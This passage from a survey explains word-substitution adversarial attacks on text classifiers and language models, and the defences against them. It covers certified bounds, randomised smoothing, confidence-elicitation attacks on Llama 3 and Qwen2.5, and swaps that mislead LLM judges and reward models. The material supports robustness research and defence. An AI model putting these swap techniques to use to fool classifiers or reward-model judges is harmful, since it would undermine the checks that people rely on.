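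| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| clever | 4 | 1 |
| smart | 3 | 0 |
| crafty | 3 | 2 |
| film | 1 | 0 |
| movie | 1 | 1 |

A toy classifier adds the vectors and subtracts the second total from the first. A result above zero means "positive", so "clever film" scores 5 − 1 = 4. To check all six combinations at once, the defender takes the range of each number:

- For the first word, the first number lies between 3 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2.
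- For the second word, the first number is 1 and the second lies between 0 and 1.
- The first total therefore lies between 4 and 5, and the second between 0 and 3.
- The score lies between 4 − 3 = 1 and 5 − 0 = 5.

The lowest possible score is above zero, so no combination can change the label. The computation grows with the number of candidates and the size of the network, while the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

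The bounds can be too cautious. Suppose that the vector of "crafty" were (5, 4) instead of (3, 2). Its contribution to the score would still be 1, and all six texts would still be positive. But the first total would range from 4 to 6 and the second from 0 to 5, so the lower bound on the score would fall to 4 − 5 = −1, and the proof would fail. That bound combines the 3 from "smart" with the 4 from "crafty", although no single word has both values. In a deep network, each layer can loosen the bounds further in this way.

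The defender therefore includes the worst-case bound in the training loss, so that training favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. This tends to lower accuracy on ordinary texts. A network that must treat "clever" and "crafty" alike can't use a distinction that may matter in real reviews, and poor candidate lists force it to ignore more such distinctions. Bouri and colleagues also describe the method as computationally demanding and conservative.

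### Random synonyms and a majority vote

SAFER, a 2020 method, uses randomised smoothing instead of intervals. The defender makes many versions of the text, replacing each word with a random member of its synonym set (which includes the word itself), and returns the label that most versions receive.

Suppose the set for "clever" is {clever, smart, crafty} and the set for "crafty" is {crafty, clever, sly}. If an attacker changes "clever" to "crafty", two of the three words that the defender may draw stay the same. Suppose also that the set for "smart" overlaps at least as much with the set for "clever", and that "film" and "movie" have the same set, so exchanging them has no effect on the random versions. The share of votes for "positive" can then fall by at most one third. If 90% of the versions of "clever film" are positive, at least about 57% remain positive after any permitted alteration,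 so the majority label cannot change. If only 80% are positive, the lower bound is 47%, which does not guarantee a positive majority.

With more words, the overlaps multiply. If the smallest overlap at position i is qᵢ, the vote share can fall by at most

1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

With five words whose sets overlap by two thirds, the possible fall is 87 percentage points, which is too large for any guarantee. A guarantee for longer texts therefore requires sets that overlap almost completely or a limit on how many words the attacker may change.

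The calculation uses only predicted labels, so it applies to BERT or any other classifier. But the defender has to run the classifier many times for each text. Because the vote share is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability. Accuracy can fall here too, since the classifier has to label texts full of random synonyms, some of which match the wrong sense of the original word.

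### Bounds on slope and curvature

Recent certified methods limit how sharply the output can change. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses growth bound matrices for this. If F is one of the network's outputs, x the input vector and δⱼ the change in its jth number, then

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ|,

where Mⱼ is the steepest slope that F can have in direction j anywhere in the permitted region. In the toy classifier both values of M are 1. Changing "clever" from (4, 1) to "crafty" at (3, 2) moves each number by 1, so the score can change by at most 2. Training adds the entries of M to the loss to keep them small.

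Bouri and colleagues add a bound on curvature, Tⱼₖ, and give the limit as

Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

The formula doesn't support the claim that the guarantee is tighter. M already limits the slope everywhere in the region, so the first sum is a valid limit on its own wherever the region has no gaps, and adding a second sum that is never negative cannot tighten it. The curvature term would tighten the limit if the first sum used the slope at x. Any gain must therefore come from training, where penalising curvature may produce a smoother network.

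Bouri and colleagues report certified accuracy of 90.7% on Yahoo, about 23.4% better than growth bound matrices alone. The 90.7% figure is hard to interpret because certified accuracy as a share of all texts cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, and in *PivotAttack* an ordinary convolutional network classified only 71.1% of unaltered Yahoo texts correctly and an LSTM 73.7%. Bouri and colleagues may have used an easier version of the dataset or counted only texts that the model first classified correctly. Their method covers LSTMs and convolutional networks, so their results do not show whether a similar approach would work for large transformers.

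### Words outside the candidate sets

Zhang and colleagues tested certified training with two attacks on SST-2. The genetic attack used the same synonym lists as the training, while BAE took its candidates from BERT, which could suggest words outside those lists. The models below used interval bound propagation, except the transformer, which used a related method from 2020 that covers up to six substitutions.

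| Model | Genetic: ordinary training | Genetic: certified training | BAE: ordinary training | BAE: certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts only | 57.0% | 28.0% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| Convolutional network | 62.0% | 23.0% | 71.0% | 64.4% |
| LSTM | 60.0% | 24.0% | 68.3% | 61.0% |
| Transformer, three layers | 73.0% | 56.0% | 74.3% | 71.6% |

Certified training more than halved the genetic attack's success rate against the first three models, but barely affected BAE. The genetic attack still succeeded on 23% to 56% of texts because certified training makes proofs possible for more texts, but not for all of them.

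BAE's figures overstate how vulnerable models are to substitutions outside a defence's candidate sets. In one of its successes, BAE changed "resembles a bad high school production" to "resembles a great high school production", so the model's new prediction was correct. A defender has no reason to guarantee the same prediction for "bad" and "great". The figures still show that a guarantee covers only the substitutions in its candidate sets, and Bouri and colleagues object that many certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

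A guarantee also covers only the text for which the defender calculated it, so an altered sentence needs its own proof. Zhang and colleagues searched for sentences near each test sentence where one synonym swap changes the predicted label. Even against the certified convolutional network, they found one for 96% of the test sentences.

### Detecting substitutions

A defender can also try to recognise altered texts. According to Bouri and colleagues, spelling and grammar correction helps against misspellings and some paraphrases but generally fails against word substitution. Hauser and colleagues found rare replacements in TextFooler's texts, so a defender could also replace each rare word with a more common synonym and flag the text if the label changes. This test would also flag some genuine texts with unusual vocabulary. An attacker who knew about it could filter out rare candidates, but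 would then have fewer substitutes to choose from.

A service can also watch for the long runs of similar queries that a search produces, but that would not stop an attack such as SEP-Attack, which searches on substitute models.

### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify text zero-shot, from a prompt that describes the labels, or after fine-tuning on labelled examples. *PivotAttack* tests both settings with its label-only attack, again using counter-fitted candidates and 100 queries per text. The victims are Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion, alongside BERT and DistilBERT. The table gives the attack's success rate, with the victim's accuracy on unaltered texts in brackets.

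| Victim | Yelp | Amazon | MR | SST-2 | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7% (96.5%) | 15.5% (94.2%) | 47.5% (85.0%) | 30.6% (98.6%) | 39.7% (79.1%) |
| DistilBERT | 8.6% (96.3%) | 11.7% (96.1%) | 33.5% (97.6%) | 32.4% (98.6%) | 37.1% (78.9%) |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9% (98.3%) | 6.5% (97.1%) | 32.1% (97.0%) | 29.6% (95.8%) | 46.2% (64.0%) |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 16.1% (89.0%) | 21.8% (88.5%) | 44.1% (79.7%) | 52.6% (85.3%) | 93.5% (23.7%) |
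| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 39.8% (81.7%) | 34.9% (79.7%) | 62.2% (71.5%) | 54.6% (61.0%) | 88.7% (19.6%) |

The highest zero-shot success rates come from models that could hardly do the task, which weakens the paper's claim that these results show large language models are highly vulnerable. Yahoo has ten topics, so guessing would give about 10% accuracy, and zero-shot Qwen2.5 reached only 23.7%. Many of its correct answers were probably close calls or luck, so almost any rewording could change them. The attack's 93.5% success rate there means it changed the model's answer from right to wrong on about 22 of every 100 texts. The model had already mislabelled another 76 before the attack.

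Fine-tuning the same Qwen2.5 lowered the attack's success rate on every dataset, by 12 to 47 points. How well a model has learned the task therefore seems to matter more than its size. The attack succeeded less often against fine-tuned Qwen2.5 than against DistilBERT on Yelp and Amazon reviews, about as often on MR and SST-2, and more often on Yahoo, where Qwen2.5 was also less accurate. The search method made less difference than the victim model. Across the eight attacks, success rates against fine-tuned Qwen2.5 varied by at most 7.6 points on any dataset.

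The low rates on long reviews are partly due to the limit of 100 queries. With access to the model's scores and about 430 queries, Belde and colleagues fooled Llama 3 on nearly every IMDB review. Llama 3 was only slightly harder to fool than DistilBERT in that study, as was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 in the tests of OASIS on Yahoo.

### Stated confidence as a score

An attacker who can't see a language model's probabilities can still ask the model how confident it is. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) did this in *Confidence Elicitation* with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on SST-2, AG News and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning).

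The attacker uses one prompt to get a list of guesses, 20 for SST-2 and AG News, and another to get the confidence in each guess, from "Lowest" (1 point) to "Highest" (5 points). Apart from small constants, a label's score is its share of all the points. Suppose there are only three guesses: "positive" with high confidence (4 points), "positive" with medium confidence (3) and "negative" with low confidence (2). The score for "positive" is 7/9, or 0.78. If a swap changes the confidence in the second guess to low and in the third to medium, the score falls to 6/9, or 0.67, and the attacker learns that the swap helped even though the label is the same.

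The attack randomly selects up to five words, tries each word's counter-fitted synonyms and keeps swaps that lower the score. Formento and colleagues report a higher success rate than SSPAttack, with fewer queries and texts closer to the originals. The results show that the distinction between score access and label-only access is less clear for language models than for ordinary classifiers. But the combined points also determine which label counts as the model's answer, so a text that changes the label under this procedure may not change it when a user asks the same model for one label.

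Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, adapted TextFooler in a similar way, replacing the victim's probabilities with its stated confidence. They mainly attacked Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, and checked the results on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Across all attacks and settings, up to 100% of originally correct answers changed. That maximum is weak evidence about synonym substitution in classification, because the tasks were medical, legal and general questions, and some of the attacks also misspelled, moved or removed words, or added trigger phrases.

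Language models are also used to judge other models' output, and word swaps can mislead these judges. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacks search systems, generative models and reward models, which score answers during training. Swaps chosen with the help of a masked language model still succeeded, and they produced much more readable text than swaps chosen using gradients.

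### Do the altered texts also mislead people?

None of these tests on language models shows how often readers would give the altered texts their original labels. In *PivotAttack*, ten computer science students judged whether the attack had picked sensible words, but not whether the altered text kept its label. For attacks on smaller models, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers often did not give the altered texts their original labels.

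This gap matters more as classifiers improve. Even a perfect classifier would change its answer when an attack replaced "bad" with "great", so an attack with loose filters could have a high success rate against it. A high success rate may therefore result more from the candidates than from weakness in the model, while a low rate under loose filters and generous query limits is good evidence that the model resists substitution. To measure the model's weakness, researchers would have to show people the texts that changed its answer and count only those to which people still gave the original label.

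The evidence also doesn't cover current systems. The classification results above come from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, or from versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 released in 2024. The largest models tested, GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, date from the same year and were tested on questions instead of classification tasks. Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 had a small advantage over DistilBERT on long reviews, which hints that larger models resist swaps somewhat better, but this is too little evidence to predict how a frontier model of late 2026 would perform.
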